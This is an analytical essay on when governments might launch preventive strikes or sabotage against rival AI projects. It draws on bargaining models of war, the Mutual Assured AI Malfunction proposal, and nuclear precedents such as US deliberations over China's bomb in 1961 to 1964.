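# Windows of Opportunity and Vulnerability: The Timing of Strikes on Rival AI Projects

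## What a closing window is, and what striking an AI project would mean

A government competing in artificial intelligence (AI) may one day hear from its intelligence officers that a rival is perhaps months from a breakthrough that would make the rival far stronger than anyone else. The government can sabotage or attack the project now, or it can wait in the hope that the report is wrong or that its own researchers catch up. Acting risks a war over a danger that may never arrive, while waiting risks letting the rival finish the project or protect it too well to attack. Political scientists use the word "window" for a period in which such a chance to act exists but is running out.

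The term "breakthrough" covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A project with AGI might reach superintelligence through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Superintelligence could arise very quickly this way and give one state a decisive advantage, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Some analysts worry, for instance, that AI could cancel an adversary's nuclear deterrent by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making possible an impenetrable missile defence, though others are less worried.

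The trailing government fears what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep that position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers the case where the United States is ahead, notes that a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one. Foreign governments might expect Washington to use that larger lead to threaten their countries' survival, which could tempt them into preventive conflict. The paper also points out that a decisive advantage would be hard to get, because its holder would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack below disastrous levels, and that would require many technical conditions to hold. But a government weighing a strike would have to act on its beliefs about its rival before anyone could check them.

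### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

A window of opportunity is a limited period in which a state can still act effectively against a rival with consequences it will accept. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state, or its AI project, is exposed to attack or coercion that it could later resist. One state's window of opportunity largely coincides with its rival's window of vulnerability. Suppose country A trails country B in AI development, and B's data centres (the buildings that house its computers) stand above ground with ordinary commercial security. B plans to spend the next year hardening the project, which means making it more resistant to attack through better cyber defence, burial, dispersal or spare capacity. Until the hardening is complete, A can still do B serious damage, so the year is both A's window of opportunity and B's window of vulnerability.

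The match is not perfect, because A's window also depends on what losses A will accept, which B cannot see. If B deploys new missiles, A's leaders may think they have lost their chance, even though B's data centres are as exposed as before. B may then keep rushing to protect itself against an attack that nobody is planning.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera uses these terms slightly differently in *Causes of War* (1999). He defines a window as a period when a state's relative strength is declining or about to decline, and both kinds of window belong to the declining state. Its window of opportunity is its fading chance to attack, and its window of vulnerability is its growing exposure. In his terms, country A has both windows at once, because it is losing its chance to stop B while B grows stronger and more dangerous to it. He argues that the declining state wants any war to come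 early and the rising state wants to avoid war until the shift in power is complete, which applies under either usage.

Windows also vary in length, and a short one can sit inside a long one. In Van Evera's example, German leaders in 1914 saw a window of about three years, because Russia had planned a military build-up for 1914–17. Once mobilisation began, they had another of only several weeks, because Germany could mobilise a month faster than Russia and would lose that head start if it waited. An AI rivalry could likewise have a long window, as one side gradually accumulates more chips and electricity over years, and within it a short one of a few months, as a particular project nears completion.

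Governments often perceive windows that do not exist. Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War* (2018), a set of lecture notes, calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality" and cites Bismarck's remark that to wage preventive war is usually to "commit suicide from fear of death". The room for error is arguably larger with AI than with armies, because the trailing government would have to guess both how close the rival is to finishing and what the finished system could do.

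### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack aims to keep a rival from growing stronger when the rival is not about to attack. A preemptive attack responds to a belief that the rival is about to attack. Israel's wars with Egypt include an example of each. Its 1956 attack was preventive. On Van Evera's account, Israel struck to forestall a leap in Egyptian strength after a large arms deal with Czechoslovakia the year before, and to use a rare moment when Britain and France would fight beside it. He classes Israel's 1967 attack as preemptive because Israel moved to deny Egypt the advantage of striking first. By striking first itself, Israel destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft on the first day and lost 19 of its own 197.

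Real cases usually mix the two motives. Van Evera also finds a preventive motive in the 1967 war, since Arab armies were gathering on Israel's borders and Israeli officers estimated that each day of delay would add two hundred casualties if war came. Still, the motives affect the two sides differently. An advantage to striking first gives both sides reason to hurry, since either could gain it, while a shift in power gives only the side losing power reason to hurry.

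An attack on an AI project to stop a breakthrough would ordinarily be preventive. The rival is training a model, which may look like commerce or science to the rest of the world, and it has threatened nobody. The attack would be preemptive only if the attacker believed the rival was about to attack, with AI or otherwise.

### What an AI project consists of

An AI project needs chips, data centres to hold them, electric power, staff and know-how. It produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. These assets differ greatly in how easily an attacker can reach them and how quickly the owner can replace them.

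Data centres are the easiest to find. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes them as hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and labour-intensive to build. They have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, and the sites that train the most advanced models can be much larger. Repair is slow even for a rich owner. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Gulf early in 2026 (Chan, *Iran’s revenge*, 2026), and Amazon expected to need months to restore its services there (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, 2026).

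For some countries, losing the chips is worse than losing the building. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones took out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. The data centres housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on A100 chips from the American firm Nvidia. Martin expects Russia to have trouble replacing them because it lacks access to advanced chips. A country on good terms with the suppliers could buy replacements, though they would be expensive and it would have to wait for them. The same strike can therefore set one country back by months and another by several years, but nobody has yet been able to measure the difference for a leading AI project.

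Cutting an AI project's power can stop its work while leaving the machines intact. An attack on the power supply alone would mostly delay the project until someone restored the supply or found another. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites disrupted power delivery but also damaged the buildings, and the fire-suppression systems then added water damage.

Staff and know-how are dispersed. Know-how is the accumulated knowledge of how to train a working model, including the methods, the code and the memory of what failed. It survives the loss of any single building as long as the people and their records survive. But a state can also lose it without being attacked. Russia has suffered a drain of engineers since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which Martin counts among the handicaps of its AI effort. A state with money can rebuild a data hall on a schedule, but it has no comparable schedule for replacing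 a research team that has worked together for years.

Model weights are an unusual item on the list because they are a file, which anyone with a copy can run on suitable chips. A rival who steals the weights gains a great deal, but the owner still has them. To deprive the owner of the weights, an attacker must destroy or corrupt every copy. By September 2026, Amazon had concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged facilities, but most of its customers were working again from backups or copies in other regions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. A developer that keeps its weights in several places could recover in the same way if it also had chips elsewhere to run them on.

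The delay a strike causes thus depends on which of the things it actually removes takes longest to replace, and this changes as the project goes on. While a model is still in training, losing the chips halts the training. Once training is over and copies exist in several places, the same strike leaves the owner with the model but too few chips. That may still be a serious setback, since running a model at scale or using it for further research takes many chips.

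### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for a strategy based on this exposure is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, put forward in March 2025. They named it after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates its central claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable geopolitical advantage. Capable states would threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival, and the threat of sabotage would deter everyone from seeking such an advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja call this sabotage preemptive, but most of it would be preventive by the distinction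 drawn above.

MAIM is partly a descriptive claim that states can already disrupt one another's AI projects and that a standoff resembling the nuclear one is already taking shape. It is also a set of policies for keeping that standoff stable. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what goes on inside, and leave the sites unfortified.

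AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) observes that MAIM, unlike MAD, does not rest on retaliatory strikes. A nuclear power can retaliate after it is attacked, and its threat remains credible as long as its missiles survive. But a threat to sabotage an AI project is useful only while the project can still fail, so a government that relies on it must keep estimating how much time is left.

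Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the possible measures from least to most escalatory. The first is espionage, since a state must learn what its rival is building and where. The second is covert sabotage, in which the attacker degrades the work so that training yields a poor model, and the developer may blame its own engineering. The third is overt cyberattacks, which disrupt the data centres or the power supply. The fourth is kinetic strikes, meaning attacks with physical weapons such as missiles, bombs or drones. The last is wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI.

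*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that a state would get far up this ladder, or achieve much on the lower rungs. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. Strikes on data centres would do more damage, but the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. This is a serious objection to kinetic strikes, but a weaker one to covert sabotage, which an attacker can deny and which is much less clearly an act of war. The main doubt about sabotage is whether it would work.

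A window can also close for one method of attack while staying open for another. Better cyber defence may prevent sabotage by hackers but leave the buildings exposed to missiles. Burying a data centre protects it from bombs but not from a disloyal employee. So when a leading state hardens its project, the trailing state may give up or turn to a more violent method that still works.

### Three questions, and the evidence on them

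A government in this position would need answers to three questions:

1. When does the window open? The government must believe that the rival is close enough to a breakthrough to justify the risk, and that it has some means of stopping it.
2. What closes the window? Hardening can do so, and so can a growing power to retaliate, or the breakthrough itself.
3. When does a strike become futile? The point of futility is the moment after which an attack can no longer prevent, or usefully delay, what the attacker fears.

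The debate over Iran's nuclear programme produced a related phrase, the "zone of immunity", for the stage at which a programme is too well protected for a given attacker to stop. Immunity is different from futility. A project under a mountain might be immune to a particular air force while still having years of work ahead of it. Attacking an undefended project would be futile if copies of the finished weights were already stored elsewhere.

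No state is publicly known to have attacked an AI project to stop a breakthrough, so there is no direct evidence on any of this. The recent attacks on data centres had other motives. Ukraine hit Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, and the Council on Foreign Relations article expects little effect on the global AI race because Russia may lag the leaders by three to five years. Iran hit Amazon's facilities during a war already under way. We can learn from these attacks how data centres break and how long repairs take, but almost nothing about how a government would judge a rival's progress towards AGI.

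The nearest precedents for that judgement are nuclear. Some governments have attacked nuclear programmes to keep a rival from getting the bomb, and others have considered it and held back. These cases are a better guide to how governments decide whether to strike than to what a strike on an AI project would achieve, because an AI model, unlike an enrichment plant, can be copied onto a disk and carried abroad. Theory can help identify the conditions that make an early attack attractive, but not whether they hold. Measurements of AI progress and cyber capability can help in estimating how long a window might last, but not in predicting how a frightened cabinet would interpret them. Participants in exercises face the decision without its consequences. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene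 to stop China from developing AGI.

The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. Successful covert sabotage would resemble an ordinary engineering failure, and a developer that detected it might have good reasons to keep quiet.

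## Theory: why a state might attack now, and how it would choose the moment

War destroys part of what two sides are fighting over. If two governments can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree to something close to that result beforehand and share what the fighting would have destroyed. A theory of preventive attack therefore has to explain why a government would pass up such a deal. The usual explanation is that one side will soon be strong enough to break the deal.

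*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats this as a commitment problem. A state that will be much stronger later cannot credibly promise now not to exploit its strength, because no authority above states could hold it to the promise. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that the same problem underlies several kinds of war, and that it leads to fighting when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. Preemptive attacks also fit this pattern, because the decision to negotiate can itself shift power. A government that keeps negotiating when it could strike first gives its opponent the chance to do so.

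### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The prize could be territory or control over a region's trade. If they fight in the first period, the declining state wins with probability q₁. If they fight in the second, it wins with a lower probability, q₂. The winner takes the whole prize from then on, but the war permanently destroys a share d of it. Both states value the two periods equally, and the rising state makes the offers, as in Fearon's model.

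If the declining state attacks at once, it has a chance q₁ of holding a damaged prize for two periods, which is worth 2 × q₁ × (1−d) on average.

To find the value of waiting, start with the second period. By then the declining state could expect only q₂ × (1−d) from a war, so the rising state offers it exactly that much. The declining state accepts, because fighting would bring it no more. In the first period the rising state may be as generous as it likes, but it cannot give away more than the whole prize, which is 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + q₂ × (1−d), and the declining state attacks if

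2 × q₁ × (1−d) > 1 + q₂ × (1−d).

| | q₁ | q₂ | d | Attacking now | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.08 | Attack |
| Milder decline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.24 | Wait |
| Costlier war | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.06 | Wait |

In the steep decline, the two states fight although both would do better under a deal. If they split the prize 60–40 in both periods, the declining state would get 1.2 and the rising state 0.8, against 1.12 and 0.48 from a war. But the rising state would have no reason to keep to the split in the second period. To make peace worth as much to the declining state as attacking, the rising state would have to hand over the entire prize now and at least 0.12 later, and both states can foresee that it will hand over only 0.08 later. The declining state attacks because it would be 0.04 worse off under peace and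 could not trust a promise to make up the difference.

With the milder decline, the declining state could still fight fairly well in the second period, so the rising state would have to offer it 0.24. The declining state doesn't need to trust anyone to get this, because its remaining strength secures it. With the other numbers unchanged, the declining state would wait rather than attack if q₂ were above 0.15.

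When the war is more destructive, the attacker is just as likely to win but gains much less from winning. Attacking is then worth 0.84, less than the declining state could get in the first period alone without fighting. The decision changes at a d of about 0.23, and the steep decline in the top row is close to that threshold, so a small change in a government's estimate of the damage could reverse its decision.

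The results also depend on which state makes the offers. Powell gives that role to the declining state, so it keeps whatever the states save by not fighting. In the steep decline, the rising state could expect 0.72 from a war in the second period, so the declining state could offer it 0.72 and keep 0.28. Waiting would then be worth 1.28, and the declining state would not attack.

A longer future, by contrast, makes an attack more likely, because the rising state can buy its rival off only until power shifts, whereas the winner of a war keeps the prize for as long as the game lasts. With a third period after the shift, the declining state in the steep decline attacks even when it makes the offers, since attacking is worth 1.68 and waiting 1.56. If the rising state makes the offers, adding a third period leads the declining state to attack in all three rows of the table. Powell shows that when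 states are patient and the game never ends, the declining state is sure to attack if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by (1−d), is larger than d. The steep decline easily meets this condition (0.48 against 0.2), as does the milder one (0.32 against 0.2), but the costlier war narrowly fails it (0.36 against 0.4).

Both points make an attack more tempting in the case of AI. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would set the terms and expect to keep setting them for a very long time. Before then, it would have perhaps a year or two in which concessions could still dissuade its rival from attacking. In these models, however, war settles the dispute permanently, whereas sabotaging an AI project would not. The target would rebuild, and the attacker would have to decide again whether to strike. The attacker would lose less in a limited strike than in the war these models describe,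 but it would also gain much less.

### What the declining state is afraid of

In the example, the rising state never attacks anyone. The declining state goes to war to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept later, and Fearon stresses that this departs from the standard account, in which it fears being attacked. He cites the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, even if it had also conquered Saudi Arabia, but control of so much oil would have given it great bargaining power over a country that relied on it. A government that trails in AI might likewise think invasion unlikely and still expect to lose every later dispute over trade, borders or allies.

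The commitment problem can arise without suspicion. In Fearon's model, both states know each other's motives perfectly, and each knows that the other would like to avoid a war. The rising state still reneges, simply because its new position lets it get more. Actual governments also worry that motives change. *Demonstrating Restraint*, which lists ways for the United States to reassure its rivals, notes that a country's leaders may be replaced, or may want more once they have more power. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it, mostly because of the commitment problem.

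Fearon mentions two ways to avoid a preventive war. First, the rising state could give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they allowed their neighbours compensating gains in territory. An AI developer could copy its model weights for a rival at almost no cost, but the rival would need enough chips to run the model and could not easily tell whether the developer had kept a better one. Second, if the declining state could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no reason to attack in the first. But when the second period came, it would be better off accepting the worse terms than fighting.

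Powell also describes a reason to attack that involves no shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find the expense unbearable. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States would have to be ready at every moment to do the Soviet Union more damage than the Soviets could do in return. He thought that carrying this burden indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the government might have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. In Powell's model, at least one side prefers war whenever the war would destroy less than the two sides spend on guarding against each other. Permanently watching a rival's AI laboratories and staying ready to sabotage them could also be expensive. But it would probably cost far less than a nuclear arms race, so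 this seems the weaker of Powell's two reasons in the case of AI.

### Whether states jump through windows

The theory identifies conditions under which an attack would be rational, but historians and political scientists disagree about how often governments act on them. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Van Evera also considers windows a serious cause of war, partly because they hinder diplomacy. A state that expects to decline has little use for an agreement that its rival will later be strong enough to break, and it has no time for long negotiations. Fearon credits Van Evera as the only scholar he knew of who had analysed at length how credible commitment bears on preventive war.

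Richard Ned Lebow was more sceptical in *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984). He was writing during an American debate over a "window of vulnerability", the fear that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American land-based missiles in a first strike. He doubted that states generally exploit such moments, although many people assumed that Moscow would. Imperial Germany's behaviour supports his doubt. It did not attack Russia in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, but went to war in 1914, when Russia had largely recovered.

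Taylor and Lebow could both be right, because Taylor starts from wars and finds a preventive motive in each, while Lebow starts from opportunities to attack and finds that governments let many of them pass. A government wondering whether its rival will strike needs Lebow's kind of count, since Taylor's leaves out the opportunities that passed without a war.

Even the outbreak of war in 1914 does not follow the theory exactly. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise never to push Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but in Fearon's view the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Yet German leaders also seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made them much more willing to risk a war but probably did not cause one by itself,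 and he cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that it is rarely enough on its own. Fear of a rival's AI breakthrough might similarly lead a government to take risks in another dispute, such as one over Taiwan, that it would otherwise have avoided.

### Power shifts that a rival can hide

The examples so far assume that everybody can see the shift coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, which a government chooses to make and may be able to conceal. If its rival can observe the investment perfectly, peace holds, because the investor knows that trying to change the balance would bring on a preventive war and is deterred from investing. If the investment can go undetected, the investor may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon only once it is finished. The rival knows this, so it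 may attack without conclusive evidence that a weapons program exists.

AI development lies between these two cases. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an outsider cannot tell whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a successor model. The investment also has an ordinary commercial purpose, so a government cannot treat it alone as a sign of hostile intent. In the transparent case, a threat works because the threatened state can avoid punishment by holding back. Threats work less well when outsiders cannot easily tell whether a state is holding back.

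If the rival asked, it would have little reason to believe the answer. Fearon describes this problem between Russia and Japan before their war of 1904. Russian leaders were sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Much of this disagreement came from Japan's private knowledge of its own army and of Russian weaknesses. Russia would have dismissed Japanese claims of strength as bluster, and if Japan had explained its war plan, it would have helped Russia defeat it. An AI developer has similar reasons not to reveal its true progress. It might exaggerate its progress to attract investors or impress an enemy, or play it down to avoid an attack, and detailed proof either way would give away its methods.

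Inspection is an obvious remedy, and Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) model it. One nation wants a nuclear bomb. Its enemy has an imperfect intelligence system and can demand that the first nation open its facilities, or carry out a pinpoint strike if the intelligence indicates that a bomb is present or imminent. Opening the facilities would harm the first nation, and only that nation knows how much. A refusal may therefore mean that the nation is hiding a bomb, or only that it has other secrets it values highly. An AI company's refusal to admit inspectors would be ambiguous too, since even a company doing harmless work would not want a competitor's government looking through its code.

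### Waiting for evidence

Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), study how a government in this position would choose when to attack. In their model, one state works towards a nuclear weapon in two stages while another watches. In each period the programme may advance, and the watcher either learns which stage it has reached or learns nothing. Once the weapon exists, both states know it, and the watcher has to make larger concessions from then on.

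The interesting case is a watcher that would attack immediately if it knew the programme had reached the second stage. While it thinks the programme is still in the first, it prefers to wait, because war is destructive and the programme may stall. Without a deal, it waits until the weapon seems imminent before attacking.

A period without news still changes what the watcher believes. Suppose the programme has a 30% chance per period of completing the first stage and then a 10% chance of completing the second. After one period, it has a 70% chance of still being in the first stage and a 27% chance of having reached the second without finishing. In the remaining 3% of cases, the weapon would exist and the watcher would have heard about it. If the watcher has heard nothing, it should therefore put the chance of a second-stage programme at 0.27/0.97, or 28%. By Bas and Coe's formula, this rises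 to 47% after two silent periods and 77% after five. They show that the watcher either attacks on suspicion alone after a certain number of silent periods or never does so.

If the last stage is quick, the watcher's suspicion rises only to a limit. If the chance for the first stage is still 30% but the chance for the second is 50%, the watcher's estimate that the programme has reached the second stage is 18% after one silent period and 38% after five, and it never goes above 43%. A programme that had reached the second stage would probably have finished by now, and the watcher would have noticed, so the lack of news is partly reassuring. A watcher that needs to be more than 43% sure will never attack on suspicion.

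Outcomes in this model depend heavily on chance. The same two governments, with the same interests, could end up with a weapon that surprises the watcher, a crisis that passes when reassuring news arrives, or what Bas and Coe call a "mistaken" war, in which the attacker learns too late that it could have waited. They also compare the model with the historical evidence, and report that a programme's progress and the intelligence estimates of it explain the outcomes of most of these encounters. In the model, measures that slow a programme or improve monitoring can make a weapon more likely, because a watcher who expects slow progress or better information will wait longer, and the programme may finish in the meantime.

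The model carries over to AI with one large change, which is that silence no longer shows that the project is unfinished. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, but a finished AI system can sit on a server without anyone outside the project knowing. If the quick programme from the last example could be completed in secret, then after five silent periods the watcher should think it 17% likely that the project is in the first stage, 10% likely that it is in the second, and 73% likely that it has already finished. Many people also expect an intelligence recursion to have a fast final stage. If they are right, the watcher would seldom catch a project in its last stage, and would have to choose between attacking earlier, when the project may be years from success, and probably missing the chance altogether.

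In a later paper, Bas and Coe ask when a deal could stop such a programme. They find that a deal is possible only if a damaging conflict would otherwise occur, and that it is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the watcher believes it is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, although the threat behind it is immediate conflict rather than sanctions. A state that expects the generous offer will turn down the early one and continue its programme. An AI developer's government could reason in the same way, but it would risk its rival not recognising the late stage in time to make an offer. If that stage lasts only weeks, the two governments may not have time to negotiate a deal.

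### An illustration of timing

A simple calculation brings these considerations together. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose a government suspects that a rival's AI project is dangerous, and values stopping a dangerous project at 100. A strike costs it 20, whatever the result. The value of striking in a given month is

(chance that the breakthrough has not yet happened) × (confidence that the project is dangerous) × (chance that the strike works) × 100 − 20.

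The breakthrough has a 4% chance of happening in any month, so the chance that it is still to come falls to 78% after six months, 61% after twelve and 48% after eighteen. Meanwhile, the government grows more confident as it collects evidence, but the rival is hardening the project, which lowers the chance that a strike would work.

| Month | Confidence | Strike works, with hardening | Value | Strike works, no hardening | Value |
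|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 13 | 0.8 | 18 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.8 | 19 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −11 | 0.8 | 15 |

The best time to strike is month 6 with hardening and month 12 without it. A government that expects hardening therefore attacks on weaker evidence, accepting a 40% chance that the project is harmless, compared with 20% at month 12.

Waiting raises the value of a strike as long as confidence grows faster, in percentage terms, than the other two factors combined shrink. In the first six months confidence doubles, which easily outweighs the losses. In the next six it grows by a third, which slightly more than offsets the risk that the breakthrough has already happened but falls well short of offsetting both that risk and hardening. After month 12 the state has little left to learn, and waiting lowers the value of a strike even if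 the project stays completely exposed.

A faster race can also bring the strike forward. If the monthly chance of a breakthrough were 10% instead of 4%, the value with hardening would be 4 at the start and 2 at month 6, so the government would do best to strike immediately, while it still thinks the project is probably harmless.

The attacker responds to the hardening it expects, which may differ from what the rival is doing. An announcement that all data centres will be underground within a year could provoke an attack at month 6 even if construction never starts. If the rival hardened its data centres without the attacker noticing, the attacker would still plan to strike at month 12. If it learned the truth by then, it would find that a strike was worth 5 rather than 19.

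Hardening can also prevent the attack altogether. If the cost of a strike rises from 20 to 35, perhaps because the rival has threatened to retaliate, a strike at month 12 is still worth about 4 without hardening. With hardening, the value is negative at every date in the table, so the government does not strike. Whether hardening makes a rival safer therefore depends on whether an early strike, on poor evidence, would still be worth its cost to the attacker. A project is in danger when the cost of attacking it is low today and an attack will soon become difficult.

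The example treats retaliation as a fixed loss, although in practice it could range from a diplomatic protest to nuclear war, and the attacker would not know which to expect. The rival makes no choices in the example, but a real one might speed up, hide its work or offer a deal once it sensed an attack coming. The example also assumes a single strike that either works or fails, which leaves out strikes that only delay the project and the possibility of a second strike. Finally, it assigns the same loss of 20 to hitting a harmless project as to hitting a dangerous one, which probably understates the harm of a mistake.

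The confidence column covers only the case in which the evidence against the project keeps growing, but the government must also allow for evidence that clears it. A government that is 30% confident today cannot expect to be 60% confident in six months, because if it did, it should be more confident already. Suppose that by month 6 its confidence is equally likely to have risen to 0.6 or dropped to zero. The government would then call off the strike half the time, so at the start, waiting until month 6 is worth half the figure in the table. Adjusting every date in this way makes month 6 the best time even without hardening. If the race is slower, for example with a 1% monthly chance of a breakthrough, the best time is again month 12 without hardening and month 6 with it. Hardening makes waiting less attractive in both versions, but how far it moves the date depends on the numbers, and nobody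 has reliable numbers for a real project.

### What the point of futility means

The example also shows how the point of futility differs from the close of a window of opportunity. If confidence and the chance of success change evenly between the dates in the hardening case, the value of a strike falls below zero between months 13 and 14. This government's window then closes, because the expected benefit no longer covers the cost. The point of futility comes later, when even a strike with no cost would be useless. At month 18, a strike is still worth about 9 before subtracting the cost, so a government that could act at a cost of 5 would still do so.

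The point of futility is the date after which no available method of attack would delay the rival long enough to make any difference to the attacker.

The minimum useful delay depends on what the attacker would do with the extra time. Suppose the rival is three months from a breakthrough and the attacker is ten months from its own. A strike that delays the rival by four months still leaves it three months ahead, while an eight-month delay puts the attacker one month ahead. The four-month delay is useless to an attacker that only wants to finish first, but it could be well worth having for one that wants time to negotiate or prepare its defences.

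The timing example simplifies by assuming that a strike becomes futile once the rival makes the breakthrough. It could become futile earlier, if the rival has enough spare chips and copies of its work elsewhere to recover from any strike within days. It could also become futile later, if the finished system needs a large data centre to do anything dangerous.

Wherever the point lies, the attacker cannot know whether it has passed and can only estimate the chance that it has. In the example, that chance is 22% at month 6, 39% at month 12 and 52% at month 18. Late in the race, a government might therefore launch an attack that it knows will probably achieve nothing, because the stakes are high enough to justify trying for even a small chance of success.

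Once a government is sure that the point has passed, it no longer has a motive for a preventive attack. In the two-period example, the declining state accepts its poor terms in the second period without a fight. A rival that fears an attack therefore has an incentive to claim that it has already succeeded and has stored copies of the weights safely abroad, even if it has not. The other government knows this, so it may not believe the claim even when it is true.

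## Historical cases: nuclear programmes that rivals struck or left alone

Governments have faced this choice before, over rivals' nuclear programmes. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear plants but let China test its bomb. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In each case leaders believed that after a certain event an attack would be pointless or too dangerous. They also had to judge the rival's progress from incomplete intelligence, and the intelligence on China was badly wrong.

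### The United States and China's bomb, 1961 to 1964

President John F. Kennedy dreaded a nuclear China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs from declassified documents how far he went to find a way to prevent it. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

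The United States knew little about those facilities. China had announced nothing, its plants lay deep inland, and satellites had begun to photograph the country only in August 1960. Analysts assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had, because enriching uranium is laborious and a bomb needs more uranium than plutonium. In March 1963 a spy plane photographed a fuel plant at Baotou, which made a compound used in producing enriched uranium. Analysts mistook it for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it resembled a French one. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou was months away from producing enough uranium for a bomb. Analysts knew of the plant but thought it far too small, with room for about 1,800 compressor stages when weapons-grade material required 4,000.

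Washington treated China's first nuclear test as its deadline for acting, largely for political reasons. Kennedy accepted that China would need years after a test to become a full nuclear power, but officials expected the explosion to impress China's neighbours and loosen their ties with the United States. In July 1963 the intelligence agencies thought the test might come early in 1964, but more probably later that year or in 1965. They also thought it could come at any time if China had a reactor they had missed.

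In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, listed possible measures against China, from sabotage by the Nationalist government on Taiwan to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, was hawkish, but even he called open force unrealistic. He warned that if force frightened China into signing a test ban treaty, China might not keep to it. The chiefs thought that Soviet cooperation might decide whether China gave way or the fighting spread. Kennedy therefore had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that July. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb.

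In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids to Kennedy, who asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without losing their planes. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for an air attack with conventional bombs. The plan required so many flights that the Chiefs suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same plants.

In two studies, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, became the first civilian official to examine in detail whether an attack was worth making. In the first, which he circulated in October 1963, he concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not alter the balance of power in Asia, because American weapons could reach China while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. He expected China's leaders to use the bomb for political effect and to stay cautious about war.

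Johnson's second study, of April 1964, compared attacks on China's nuclear facilities by American bombers, Taiwanese bombers, agents inside China and a Taiwanese sabotage team arriving by air. A team of a hundred men could do great damage, and Johnson considered covert action the most politically feasible option. But the United States might not have located every target, and China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, so an attack would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and foreign opinion would condemn an unprovoked attack.

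On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than have the United States attack alone and without provocation. Johnson agreed. He left open an attack during a war with China, or joint action with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador made clear that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate, though Burr and Richelson cannot tell how much that affected his decision.

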